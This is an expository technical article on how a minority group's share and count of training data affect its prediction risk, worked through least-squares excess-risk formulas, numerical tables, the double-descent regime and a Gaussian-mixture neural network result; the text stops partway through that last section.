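# When more training data from a minority group helps a model, and when it does not

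## Groups, shares and risks

A machine-learning model learns to predict a label from an input by fitting examples that contain both. It might use a chest X-ray to predict a diagnosis, or a loan application to predict whether the borrower will repay. The examples usually come from several groups, meaning parts of the population that share an attribute such as sex, ethnicity or the hospital where they received care. Groups seldom supply equal numbers of examples. The group with the smaller share of the training data is the minority group, even if it is a majority of the country's population. Models often make more mistakes on the minority group.

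In a well-known case from face analysis, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. According to *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021), companies responded by collecting more data for the groups their products had handled poorly, and often raised overall accuracy as well.

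That response reflects the common expectation that a group needs more data if a model serves it badly. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) argued that collecting data often narrows the gap between groups without reducing accuracy. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) lists too small a sample among the reasons an algorithm can be less accurate for a group. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to these consensus recommendations. The expectation is plausible because, when a model is trained on only a few people from a group, chance features of those people can pass for facts about the whole group. A small group also has little influence on the fitted model, so extra examples should help with both problems.

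Later work has qualified this. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, list a growing number of studies in which balancing the data did not help a group or made things worse. There were earlier hints that a small share of the data does not by itself mean poor predictions. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, the model's loss was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.4% of the data, rather than for white patients, who made up 70.8%.

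### Loss and risk

A loss function assigns a number to each prediction according to how wrong it is. For yes-or-no labels the simplest loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise; for numerical labels the usual choice is the squared difference between prediction and truth. The most common way to train a model $f$ is to choose its parameters so as to minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

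$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its label. The name for this is empirical risk minimisation. Nothing in the formula refers to groups, but they enter all the same. If a fraction $p$ of the examples comes from the minority, then $\hat R$ equals $(1-p)$ times the majority's average training loss plus $p$ times the minority's. So the share does two jobs at once, since it sets how much evidence the model gets about each group and also how much each group's errors count in training.

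A model in use has to perform well on new examples. The group risk is the expected loss on a new example from one group. The average risk is the expected loss over all groups, weighted by group proportions that have to be specified. If a model is tested on 1,000 new people, 900 from the majority and 100 from the minority, and is right about 873 of the majority and 60 of the minority, its accuracy is 97% for the majority, 60% for the minority and 93.3% overall. With a loss of 1 per mistake, the risk is 0.03 for the majority, 0.40 for the minority and 0.067 on average. A different model that was right about 855 of the majority and 78 of the minority would have the same overall accuracy but a much smaller gap between the groups, so an average alone is a poor guide to how well a model performs for a minority.

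More data can remove only part of a risk. In *Learning theory from first principles*, Bach (2020) splits the gap in risk between a trained model and the best conceivable predictor into two parts. The approximation error comes from the kind of model chosen. For example, a straight line cannot fit a curve, however many data points there are. The estimation error comes from having finite data, and it typically shrinks as $n$ grows. Bach calls the sum of the two "excess risk". Much of the work on groups uses the term for the estimation error alone, which is the trained model's risk minus that of the best model of the same kind. The term has this narrower meaning from here on.

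Chen and colleagues applied a similar split to the gap between groups. They divided a group's expected loss into noise (the inputs do not determine the label), bias (the model is too rigid for that group) and variance (the predictions would have differed with another training sample). More examples reduce the variance, but they do not make the model less rigid, and reducing the noise requires measuring something new about each person. On census data, the model predicted whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars. The gap between men and women in false negatives (high earners whom the model took for low earners) fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000. Extrapolation suggests that gaps of about 0.04 in false negatives and 0.08 in false positives would remain with unlimited data. The experiment enlarged the whole dataset and left the women's share roughly unchanged, so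 it is evidence that more data helps, but not that a larger share does.

### Clouds of points

To see how groups can differ in their inputs, suppose each input consists of two measurements on a patient, say blood pressure and heart rate, each on a standardised scale. If we plot one measurement on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical, each patient is a dot and each group is a cloud of dots.

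A group's mean is the centre of its cloud of data points. The mean's offset is its distance from either zero or another group's mean. Some theoretical results depend on the first distance and others on the second.

The covariance matrix describes the spread around the centre. For two measurements it might be

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The numbers on the diagonal are the variances, and this cloud is more spread out vertically than horizontally. The 0.6 off the diagonal means that the two measurements tend to rise together, so the cloud tilts upwards to the right. If it were zero, the cloud would not tilt. The variance is about 2.28 along the cloud's longest axis and about 0.72 along its shortest. Theorists who want one number for the spread often use the largest variance in any direction, which they call the norm of the matrix and write $\|\Sigma\|$. Real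 inputs have many more than two dimensions (an image has one for every pixel), but the same ideas apply.

A Gaussian distribution is the bell curve extended to such clouds. Dots are densest at the centre and thin out along ellipses, and the mean and covariance fix everything about the shape. A Gaussian mixture puts several of these clouds in one dataset. For two groups,

$$x \sim (1-p)\,\mathcal N(\mu_1, \Sigma_1) + p\,\mathcal N(\mu_2, \Sigma_2),$$

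which describes a draw in two steps: pick the minority with probability $p$ and the majority otherwise, then pick a point from that group's cloud. Li, Zhang and colleagues use this model in *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?* (2024), with any number $L$ of groups, and call a group a minority if its share is below $1/L$. Actual patients and photographs do not come in neat Gaussian clouds. The attraction of the model is that share, offset and spread are separate quantities in it, so a theorist can change one and hold the others still.

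Rebalancing the data towards the minority gives the model more information about that group, but it also changes the overall distribution of training inputs, which may be unwelcome. Suppose there is a single measurement with the same mean in both groups and a variance of 1 in the majority and 4 in the minority. The variance of the pooled data is then 1.3 when the minority's share $p$ is 0.1 and 2.5 when $p$ is 0.5. If the group means differ by $d$, the pooled variance grows by a further $p(1-p)d^2$.

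### Added examples and swapped ones

Discussions of "more minority data" often conflate several changes that have different consequences. One distinction is between addition, which adds minority examples to the dataset, and reallocation, which replaces majority examples with minority ones. In a dataset of 900 majority and 100 minority examples, adding 200 minority examples raises the minority share $p$ from 10% to 25% and the total to 1,200. Reallocation reaches the same share with the total still at 1,000 by replacing 150 majority examples, leaving 750 majority and 250 minority examples. The model loses whatever it might have learned from those 150 examples that was useful to everyone.

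A minority group's count and share can move in opposite directions. If a second hospital contributes 1,000 records, 50 of them from the minority, the minority's count rises from 100 to 150 while its share falls from 10% to 7.5%. Empirical studies change the training data in different ways, so their results are not directly comparable. Alloula and colleagues fix the number of training examples and vary the mix, whereas *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), a study of intensive-care data, adds records from other sources.

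### One rule or two

The value of the discarded majority examples depends on whether the groups share a rule, meaning that the same true relation between inputs and labels holds in both. Suppose the label is exactly twice the input in both groups. A model that multiplies the input by a slope $b$ will learn $b = 2$ given enough data, and the minority's share of the data affects only how fast it does so.

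Now suppose the label equals twice the input in the majority and equals the input in the minority. If inputs in both groups have mean zero and variance one, the group risks are $(2-b)^2$ and $(1-b)^2$. With unlimited data and $p = 0.1$, minimising the average loss gives $b = 1.9$, for a risk of 0.01 in the majority and 0.81 in the minority. At $p = 0.5$ it gives $b = 1.5$ and a risk of 0.25 in each group. A larger share helps the minority here by moving $b$ closer to 1, which raises the majority's risk.

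The law sometimes leaves little choice but to use a single model for groups with different rules. In American lending, for example, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is commonly read as ruling out separate models for different groups, even though credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved borrowers (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025, *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*).

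There are cases in between. Rolf and colleagues work out one in which two groups share the slopes of a linear rule but start from different baselines, and the model knows who belongs to which group. With $n_g$ examples from the group, $n$ in total, $d$ inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$, least-squares fitting gives a group risk of

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n_g} + O\!\left(\frac{d}{n}\right)\right).$$

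The 1 is noise that no dataset removes. The term $1/n_g$ is the error from estimating the group's own baseline, which only the group's own examples can reduce. The last term, of order $d/n$, is the error from estimating the slopes, and examples from any group reduce it equally well. In the dataset of 900 and 100, swapping 200 majority examples for minority ones cuts $1/n_g$ for the minority from 0.01 to about 0.003 and doesn't change the last term. If the rule has many inputs, the last term is likely to be larger, so the swap helps little. Adding 200 minority examples without removing any others would reduce both terms.

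### Whose average

Averaging risk across groups requires weights, and more than one choice is reasonable. Rolf and colleagues weight each group by its prevalence in the population, which they distinguish from its share of the training data. Fallah and colleagues treat the weights as a decision about whose errors matter. If one of two groups makes up 90% of the population, a planner might give it a weight of 0.9, or might choose 0.5 so that the smaller group's errors count as much as the larger group's.

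A group's best training share can differ from its weight in the average risk. Rolf and colleagues model each group's risk as a constant plus one term that shrinks with the group's own count and another that shrinks with the total. If the groups differ only in prevalence, the allocation that minimises average risk gives small groups more than their prevalence. For a minority of 10%, and with the first term proportional to $1/n_g$, their formula puts the best training share at 25%. This is perhaps the neatest argument for oversampling minorities, since it depends only on average risk and not on fairness. But part of the conclusion is built into the model, in which a group's risk can never rise when its own count goes up and the total stays fixed. The constants are also hard to estimate. Rolf and colleagues used pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews to choose the mix for a new training set of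 40,000, this time aiming for the lowest loss on the worse-off genre. Across ten pilots, the estimated best share for one genre ranged from practically zero to 0.82.

Li and colleagues make a third choice, and it needs some care. They define average risk over the same mixture that generates the training data, so the weights are the training shares themselves. When $p$ changes, the average changes with it, whether or not the model has. The group risks from the earlier example show how far this can go:

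| Situation | $p$ | Majority risk | Minority risk | Average, weights follow $p$ | Average, weights fixed at 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Larger share, same group risks | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.141 | 0.067 |
| Larger share, lower minority risk | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.111 | 0.057 |

In the second row, the moving average more than doubles although the model performs the same on both groups as before. In the third, the model has improved for the minority and got no worse for the majority, yet the moving average still rises by two thirds, while the fixed average falls. The moving average is a valid measure of performance on a population with the same mix as the training data, but it cannot show whether a larger share has helped the minority. The group risk is the right measure for that.

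## One linear rule shared by both groups

In the simplest case, both groups follow the same linear rule, their labels are equally noisy, and the model is itself linear. Examples from either group then help estimate the same slopes, and the groups can differ only in where their inputs lie. When inputs have the same distribution in both groups, a group's risk depends only on the total number of examples, not on the minority's share of them. In one of their examples, Rolf and colleagues expect this result if groups make no difference to prediction and the model allows for that. But when the input distributions differ, the share also matters, and replacing majority examples with minority ones can make predictions worse for the minority itself.

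### From noisy labels to a group's risk

Let each input $x$ consist of $d$ measurements, and let the label be

$$y = x^\top \beta + \varepsilon,$$

where $\beta$ holds the $d$ true slopes and the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in both groups. Stack the $n$ training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $Y$. Least squares then gives the estimate $\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top Y$. Substituting the true rule for $Y$ leaves

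$$\hat\beta - \beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \varepsilon .$$

The error in the slopes comes entirely from the noise in the training labels. For given inputs, this error has mean zero and covariance matrix $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$. On a new input $x$, the prediction differs from the true rule by $x^\top(\hat\beta-\beta)$, and the expected square of this difference is $\sigma^2\, x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x$.

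Two averages turn this into a group's excess risk. The first is over new inputs from group $g$. It brings in the group's second-moment matrix $S_g$, which is the average of $xx^\top$ over the group and equals $\Sigma_g + \mu_g\mu_g^\top$, the covariance plus a term for the offset of the group's mean from zero. The second is over the training inputs. With many examples, $X^\top X$ settles close to $nM$, where

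$$M = (1-p)\,S_1 + p\,S_2$$

is the average of the two groups' second-moment matrices, weighted by their shares (group 1 is the majority and group 2 the minority). Together they give

$$\text{excess risk of group } g \;\approx\; \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\!\left(S_g M^{-1}\right),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If both groups have the same second-moment matrix, $M$ equals it too, the trace is $d$, and each group's excess risk is $\sigma^2 d/n$ at any share. This is the case in which the expectation of Rolf and colleagues holds.

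The formula is well known in research on covariate shift, where the inputs a model meets in use are distributed differently from its training inputs but the rule stays the same. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a bound of this form for a wide class of models, including logistic regression, and credit the first large-sample analysis to Hidetoshi Shimodaira (2000). In place of $S_g$ and $M$, their bound has Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely data from a distribution determine the parameters. In linear regression, the Fisher information of one example is its second-moment matrix divided by $\sigma^2$. Their interpretation of the two factors therefore applies here too: the inverse matrix measures how imprecisely the training data determine the slopes, and the matrix in front of it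 measures how much that imprecision increases the error on the population where people will use the model. They also prove that, with enough data, no other estimation method can improve on the plain fit by more than a constant factor. In this setting, any large improvement for a minority group therefore has to come from different data rather than a better algorithm.

### What one example is worth

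Each training example adds $xx^\top/\sigma^2$ to the total information about the slopes, whichever group it comes from. With a single feature, this is $x^2/\sigma^2$, so an example at $x=2$ adds four times as much information as one at $x=1$, and an example near zero adds almost none. If noise shifts the label by 0.5, the slope estimated from that example alone shifts by 0.5 at $x=1$ but only by 0.25 at $x=2$, and halving the typical error quadruples the precision.

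With several measurements this bookkeeping applies direction by direction. Suppose the measurements are uncorrelated within each group and have mean zero. Write $s_{g,j}$ for the variance of measurement $j$ in group $g$, and $m_j$ for its share-weighted average over the groups. The trace becomes

$$\operatorname{tr}(S_g M^{-1}) = \sum_{j=1}^d \frac{s_{g,j}}{m_j}.$$

A measurement therefore adds a lot to a group's error when it varies widely within the group but little in the training data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, reach the same result for any number of data sources that share one regression function. In their analysis, a source contributes information in proportion to its number of examples divided by its noise variance, and contributes more in directions where its inputs vary widely.

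It follows that a swap helps the minority only if minority examples are the better evidence about the directions that matter for minority predictions. Differentiating the trace with respect to $p$ makes this exact. A small increase in the minority's share at fixed $n$ lowers the minority's excess risk when

$$\operatorname{tr}\!\left(S_2 M^{-1} S_2 M^{-1}\right) > \operatorname{tr}\!\left(S_2 M^{-1} S_1 M^{-1}\right)$$

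and raises it when the inequality points the other way. The two sides differ only in whether the information comes from a minority example ($S_2$) or a majority example ($S_1$).

Choosing $p$ is thus a small version of optimal experimental design, the statistical problem of deciding at which inputs to take measurements. Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues (2015), in *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, use the same trace to decide which examples from an unlabelled pool to label. They look for the sampling distribution that minimizes the trace for the whole pool. For most models that requires a rough first estimate of the parameters, because the information depends on them. In linear regression the information depends only on the inputs, so a researcher could compute the best mix before seeing any labels. Someone who rebalances groups has much less freedom,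 because they can choose how many people to take from each group but not which people.

### A narrow minority and a wide one

Let there be $d=10$ uncorrelated measurements with mean zero in both groups, noise variance 1, and variance 1 for every measurement in the majority. Each measurement has variance $v$ in the minority. Then $M$ is just the number $1-p+pv$ times the identity matrix, and the excess risks are

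$$\text{majority: } \frac{10}{n\,(1-p+pv)}, \qquad \text{minority: } \frac{10\,v}{n\,(1-p+pv)} .$$

Start from 900 majority and 100 minority examples and raise the minority's share to one half, either by reallocation or by addition.

| Minority variance | Majority + minority examples | Minority excess risk | Majority excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 900 + 100 (start) | 0.0027 | 0.0108 |
| 1/4 | 500 + 500 (reallocation) | 0.0040 | 0.0160 |
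| 1/4 | 900 + 900 (addition) | 0.0022 | 0.0089 |
| 4 | 900 + 100 (start) | 0.0308 | 0.0077 |
| 4 | 500 + 500 (reallocation) | 0.0160 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | 900 + 900 (addition) | 0.0089 | 0.0022 |

When the minority is the narrower group, with variance 1/4, reallocation increases its excess risk by almost half. Each minority example carries a quarter of the information of a majority example, so the starting dataset is equivalent to $900 + 100/4 = 925$ majority examples and the balanced one to only $500 + 500/4 = 625$. The majority also does worse, since both groups rely on the same slopes. Adding minority examples instead raises the total to 1,125 and helps both groups. When the minority has variance 4, each of its examples is worth four majority examples, and reallocation nearly halves both groups' excess risk.

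For the narrow minority, the best minority share at fixed $n$ is zero. A thousand majority examples would give the minority an excess risk of 0.0025, and a thousand of its own would give it 0.0100. This is because points spread far along a line give a better estimate of its slope, even if predictions are needed only on a short stretch. The scaling model of Rolf and colleagues rules out such a result by construction.

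The narrow minority was better served than the majority from the start, with a quarter of its excess risk, because errors in the slopes have less effect on predictions close to zero. People usually call for more data when a minority is both small and worse served than the majority. That case looks more like the second half of the table, where rebalancing works. But someone who looked only at the counts would treat the two minorities the same way.

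All these effects are also small next to the noise. The total risk of the narrow minority rises from 1.0027 to 1.0040, which hardly anyone would notice in practice. With 100 measurements instead of 10, each excess risk would be about ten times as large, and with less noisy labels it would make up more of the total. The share matters most for models with many inputs and relatively few examples, as long as $n$ stays well above $d$.

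One regularity in the table bears on how to measure success. Average the two excess risks with the training shares as weights, and the result is

$$(1-p)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}(S_1M^{-1}) + p\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}(S_2M^{-1}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}(MM^{-1}) = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n},$$

which does not depend on $p$ at all. In the narrow case it is 0.0100 before the reallocation and 0.0100 after it, although both groups are worse off, because the swap shifts weight onto the group with the lower risk. With weights fixed at 0.9 and 0.1, the average rises from 0.0100 to 0.0148.

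### Groups with different centres

Groups may have the same spread but different means. How much this matters depends on whether the model fits an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. Without one, the relevant offset is the distance of each group's mean from zero. Ge and colleagues consider training inputs with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and a target population with mean $\alpha$ and variance $\tau^2$ in every direction (they write $\sigma^2$ for $\tau^2$). The trace is then $\|\alpha\|^2 + \tau^2 d$, where $d$ is the number of measurements. An offset of length 3 adds 9 to the trace, whatever the value of $d$. If the target variance is 1, this nearly doubles the excess risk with ten measurements but raises it by less than one per cent with a thousand.

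Most regressions do fit an intercept, and then the offset between the groups is what counts. Take one measurement and treat the intercept as the slope of a second input that always equals 1. If the pooled training data have mean $m$ and variance $V$, then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & m \\ m & V + m^2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \frac{1}{V}\begin{pmatrix} V+m^2 & -m \\ -m & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $M^{-1}$ on both sides by the vector $(1, x)$ gives $1 + (x-m)^2/V$. The 1 is the cost of not knowing the height of the line, and the second term is the cost of not knowing its slope, which grows with the distance from the middle of the training data. Averaging over a group with mean $\mu_g$ and variance $v_g$ yields

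$$\text{excess risk of group } g \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[\,1 + \frac{v_g}{V} + \frac{(\mu_g - m)^2}{V}\,\right].$$

*Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift* (Hou and Zheng, 2026) gives the formula for any number of inputs. It has the same three parts: the 1, a ratio of the target group's covariance to the training data's, and the squared distance between the target and training means, measured relative to the training data's spread. The paper assumes, as we do here, that the slopes, intercept and noise variance are the same in training and in use.

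Now suppose both groups have variance 1 and their means are 3 apart. The pooled mean is $3p$ from the majority's mean and $3(1-p)$ from the minority's, and the pooled variance is $V = 1 + 9p(1-p)$. At $p=0.1$, $V=1.81$. The minority's mean is 2.7 from the pooled mean, so its bracketed term is $1 + (1+7.29)/1.81 = 5.58$. The majority's mean is 0.3 from the pooled mean, so its bracketed term is $1 + (1+0.09)/1.81 = 1.60$. Other values of $p$ give the following results.

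| Minority share $p$ | Minority excess risk, in units of $\sigma^2/n$ | Majority excess risk, in units of $\sigma^2/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 5.58 | 1.60 |
| 0.3 | 2.87 | 1.63 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 3.77 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 11.00 |

Without the offset, every entry in both columns would be 2.00. With it, the usual advice is sound. When the minority's share is small, the model has to extend a line from the majority's cluster to the minority's, three standard deviations away, and the effect of any error in the slope grows with that distance. Increasing the minority's share from 10% to 50% cuts its excess risk by almost two thirds and raises the majority's by a quarter.

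More surprisingly, the ends of the table show that the majority does better with a few minority examples in the data than with none, because distant points help estimate the slope both groups share. For the same reason, the minority does best at a share of about 82% rather than 100%. Beyond that point, removing the last majority examples raises the minority's excess risk from about 1.55 to 2.00.

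A difference in the direction of spread has much the same effect as an offset. Suppose there are two measurements with mean zero and no intercept. The first has variance 1 in the majority and 0.1 in the minority, and the second has variance 0.1 in the majority and 1 in the minority. Neither group is wider overall, yet raising the minority's share of the data from 10% to 50% cuts its excess risk from 5.37 to 2.00 in the same units, because the majority's examples carry almost no information about the second slope. The majority's excess risk rises from 1.63 to 2.00. Wu and colleagues study two sources with infinitely many directions whose variances fall off at different rates, and find conditions under which combining the sources makes the target's risk shrink at a faster rate as the data grow than it would with either source alone. Their experiments with small language models show a similar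 pattern, but the gain depends on how the two sources' spreads and sizes fit together, so diversity alone does not guarantee it.

### Why addition is safe here

In none of these examples does adding data hurt anyone, and this is no accident of the numbers. Let $A = X^\top X$ be the matrix built from the existing training inputs, and assume that they pin down all $d$ slopes. Adding one example with input $z$ changes the expected squared miss at any point $x$ from $\sigma^2 x^\top A^{-1}x$ to

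$$\sigma^2\left[x^\top A^{-1}x - \frac{(x^\top A^{-1} z)^2}{1 + z^\top A^{-1} z}\right].$$

The subtracted term is a square divided by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. Adding an example from either group therefore never makes a prediction less precise, for either group. This holds exactly, even in small samples. Reallocation adds a minority example but also removes a majority example, which can never improve precision, so the net effect depends on which of the two was more informative for the prediction. In this model, a larger minority share can reduce precision only when majority examples are removed to make room for it.

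With 900 majority and 100 minority examples in the offset data and noise variance 1, excess risk is 0.0016 for the majority and 0.0056 for the minority. Reallocating the same 1,000 examples to 500 per group brings both risks to 0.0020, which helps the minority but hurts the majority. Adding 800 minority examples instead, for 900 per group, lowers both to 0.0011. The apparent conflict between the groups came from fixing the total number of examples.

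The guarantee that more data cannot hurt requires equal label noise in both groups. Suppose each example has one measurement, with mean zero and variance 1 in both groups, the model has no intercept, and the labels have noise variance 1 in the majority and 9 in the minority. The large-sample excess risk is the same for both groups and equals the sum of the examples' noise variances divided by $n^2$. It is 0.0018 with 900 majority and 100 minority examples and 0.0028 with 900 of each, so the extra minority data increase the risk for both groups. In this example, adding a data point increases the risk if its noise variance is more than twice the average in the dataset. This happens because ordinary least squares gives noisy and clean labels the same influence. Weighting each example by the inverse of its noise variance restores the guarantee, and the extra minority data then reduce the excess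 risk from about 0.0011 to 0.0010. However, this weighting requires knowing the noise levels, and it is awkward for fairness because it gives each minority example one ninth of the influence of a majority example.

The model must also be able to express the true rule. Suppose the label is $x^2$ in both groups and the model is a straight line, with the groups again centred at 0 and 3 with variance 1. The best line for the majority is flat, at height 1, while the best line for the minority is $6x-8$. On minority inputs, the majority's line has a mean squared error of 119, compared with 2 for the minority's own line. The groups therefore conflict as they would if they followed different linear rules, and adding majority examples pulls the fitted line away from the minority's best line. Ge and colleagues prove that in some such cases the ordinary fit converges to the wrong answer for the target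 population, whereas a fit that reweights the training examples to resemble the target converges to the right one. If the model is correct, this reweighting has no benefit in large samples and can make the fit less precise.

Real models are seldom linear and seldom exactly correct, but there is some evidence that a formula of the same shape still works for them. With fixed spreads, the trace is a ratio of polynomials in the group counts. *Model Performance Scaling with Multiple Data Sources* (Hashimoto, 2021) uses the theory of optimal design to derive a simple function of that type for predicting a model's loss as the mix of training data changes. Fitted to a few training runs, the function explained about 90% of the variation in loss on two standard tasks, even well outside the range of those runs, and about 83% on machine translation and question answering. This supports the idea that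 examples from different sources contribute different amounts to a common stock of information. It is weaker evidence on whether adding data is always safe, because a curve can fit well overall and still miss the cases where extra data hurt.

### When examples are about as many as inputs

The argument for safe addition assumed that the existing data pin down all the slopes, which takes at least $d$ examples. Below that number, many different sets of slopes fit the training data perfectly, and the outcome depends on which one the algorithm picks. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, analyses gradient descent started from zero, which settles on the perfect fit with the smallest slopes. His inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. When $d$ is large, the excess risk is approximately

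$$\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)\|\beta\|^2 + \sigma^2\frac{n}{d-n} \quad (n<d), \qquad \sigma^2\frac{d}{n-d} \quad (n>d).$$

The first term for $n<d$ reflects slopes that the data have not yet revealed, and it shrinks as examples arrive. The second reflects noise in the labels, and it explodes as $n$ approaches $d$. For $d = 1{,}000$, a noise variance of 0.01 and slopes whose squares sum to 1, the formulas give these values:

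| Examples $n$ | 500 | 900 | 990 | 1,010 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess risk | 0.51 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Between 900 and 1,000 examples, more data make the model worse, and Nakkiran's simulations with the same settings follow the predicted curve closely. To see why, suppose 999 examples already cover all directions but one. A new input has a length of about 32, but its component in the missing direction is only about 1. The model must fit the new label exactly, including its noise, and can do so only by adjusting its slope in that direction. Because the component is so short, the slope has to be large. Beyond $n = d$, further examples allow the noise to average out. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the risk, not just its average, and confirms under certain assumptions that the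 increase is real.

When applied to groups, this result reverses the earlier conclusion. Suppose a hospital has data on 900 majority patients, with 1,000 measurements each, and adds 90 minority patients whose inputs have the same distribution. By Nakkiran's formula, the model's excess risk on both groups rises from 0.19 to 1.00. Replacing 90 majority patients with the 90 minority patients would have left it at 0.19.

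The composition of the data can also matter in this regime. *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers* (2020) studies least squares on two pooled datasets and shows that a mismatch between their covariance matrices can lower the risk as well as raise it, depending on the sizes of the datasets. But the peak depends on the total number of examples. *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Ramchandran and Mukherjee, 2026) considers clusters that share one linear rule but have different means, and compares a single model trained on all the data with an average of models trained on one cluster each. For plain least squares, the average does better only when the total number of examples is about equal to the number of inputs and each cluster has far fewer examples than inputs. The pooled model is then at the peak, while each separate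 model has too few examples to be near it.

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large slopes to the training loss, which rules out the extreme solutions near $n=d$. Ramchandran and Mukherjee note that even a small penalty smooths the peak away. When they treat the true slopes as random and tune the penalties optimally, the pooled model always beats the average of separate models. The narrow and wide cases above, with 10 inputs and 1,000 examples, are far from the peak even without a penalty. For a single group with variance 1, the formula for $n>d$ gives 0.0101, while the large-sample approximation gives 0.0100.

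## A neural network trained on a mixture of Gaussian groups

Least squares fits a linear rule to numerical labels, but many models give yes-or-no answers, and many of these are neural networks, whose training loss can have several local minima. Li and colleagues prove risk bounds for a small network of this kind, with a separate bound for each group, when the inputs come from a Gaussian mixture. *Learning and generalization of one-hidden-layer neural networks, going beyond standard Gaussian data* (2022), by three of the same six researchers, gave an earlier guarantee for such mixtures without separate bounds for each group. Li and colleagues' most striking conclusion is that a larger share of the training data helps the most tightly clustered group and harms the most widely spread one. The reverse was true in least squares, because widely spread examples carried more information.

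### One labelling network for all groups

An input from group $g$ consists of $d$ measurements drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_g$ and covariance $\Sigma_g$. The group supplies a share $p_g$ of the training examples, and the shares of the $L$ groups add up to 1. With four groups, any group that supplies less than a quarter of the examples is a minority. The formulas in the proof treat all groups alike, whether or not they are minorities.

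The label is 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is

$$P(y=1\mid x) = \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K \phi\big(w_j^{*\top}x\big), \qquad \phi(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

The model is a neural network with one hidden layer of $K$ units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the measurements, and the sigmoid function $\phi$ maps that sum to a value between 0 and 1. The average of these values is the probability that the label is 1. With two units whose weighted sums are 2 and −1, the sigmoids are 0.88 and 0.27, so the probability is 0.57. The true weights $w_1^*,\dots,w_K^*$, which form the matrix $W^*$, are the same for every group, so all groups share one labeling rule. With a single unit, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

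The learner is a network of the same form, with the right number of units and the right output weights ($1/K$ each), so training adjusts only the $dK$ hidden weights. It minimises the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label that occurred. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly computing the slope of the average loss and taking a small step downhill. Swapping two hidden units does not change the output, so training succeeds if it recovers the true weights with the units in any order.

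With several units, the loss is not one simple bowl, and where gradient descent ends up depends on where it starts. Li and colleagues choose the start by tensor initialisation. Write $\pi(x)$ for the density of the inputs. Integration by parts then gives

$$-\,\mathbb E\!\left[y\,\frac{\nabla \pi(x)}{\pi(x)}\right] = \frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K \mathbb E\big[\phi'(w_j^{*\top}x)\big]\,w_j^* .$$

Anyone who knows the density can estimate the left side from labelled examples. The right side is a weighted sum of the unknown vectors, but this sum alone does not determine them. Repeating the calculation with third derivatives of the density gives a sum of three-way products of each vector with itself, and an existing algorithm can recover each vector's direction from that sum. The first-order sum then gives the vectors' lengths.

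### The guarantee

The theorem applies once the number of examples $n$ exceeds a constant times $d\log^2 d$. This is about 2,100 for 100 measurements and 48,000 for 1,000, before the constant. With probability at least $1-d^{-10}$, three things then hold:

- Gradient descent converges linearly. The distance to its final weights shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. If the factor is 0.9, for example, the distance falls to a hundredth of its initial value after 44 steps.
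- The final weights lie within a distance of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ of the true ones.
- The average risk and each group's risk have upper bounds of the same order. (They turn out to be bounds on excess risk.)

The groups enter through the factors in front of these orders. Let $m_g=\|\mu_g\|$ be the distance of a group's mean from zero, and let $v_g=\|\Sigma_g\|$ and $u_g$ be its largest and smallest variance in any direction. The supplement to the paper gives closed forms, which depend on the shares through two sums:

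$$Q=\sum_g p_g\,\big(m_g+\sqrt{v_g}\big)^2, \qquad C=\sum_g p_g\,u_g\,\rho_g .$$

$Q$ measures the typical squared size of an input. $C$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the true weights, and $\rho_g$ is a positive number that depends on the group's mean, its spread and $W^*$. Leaving out constants that do not involve the shares, the factors are

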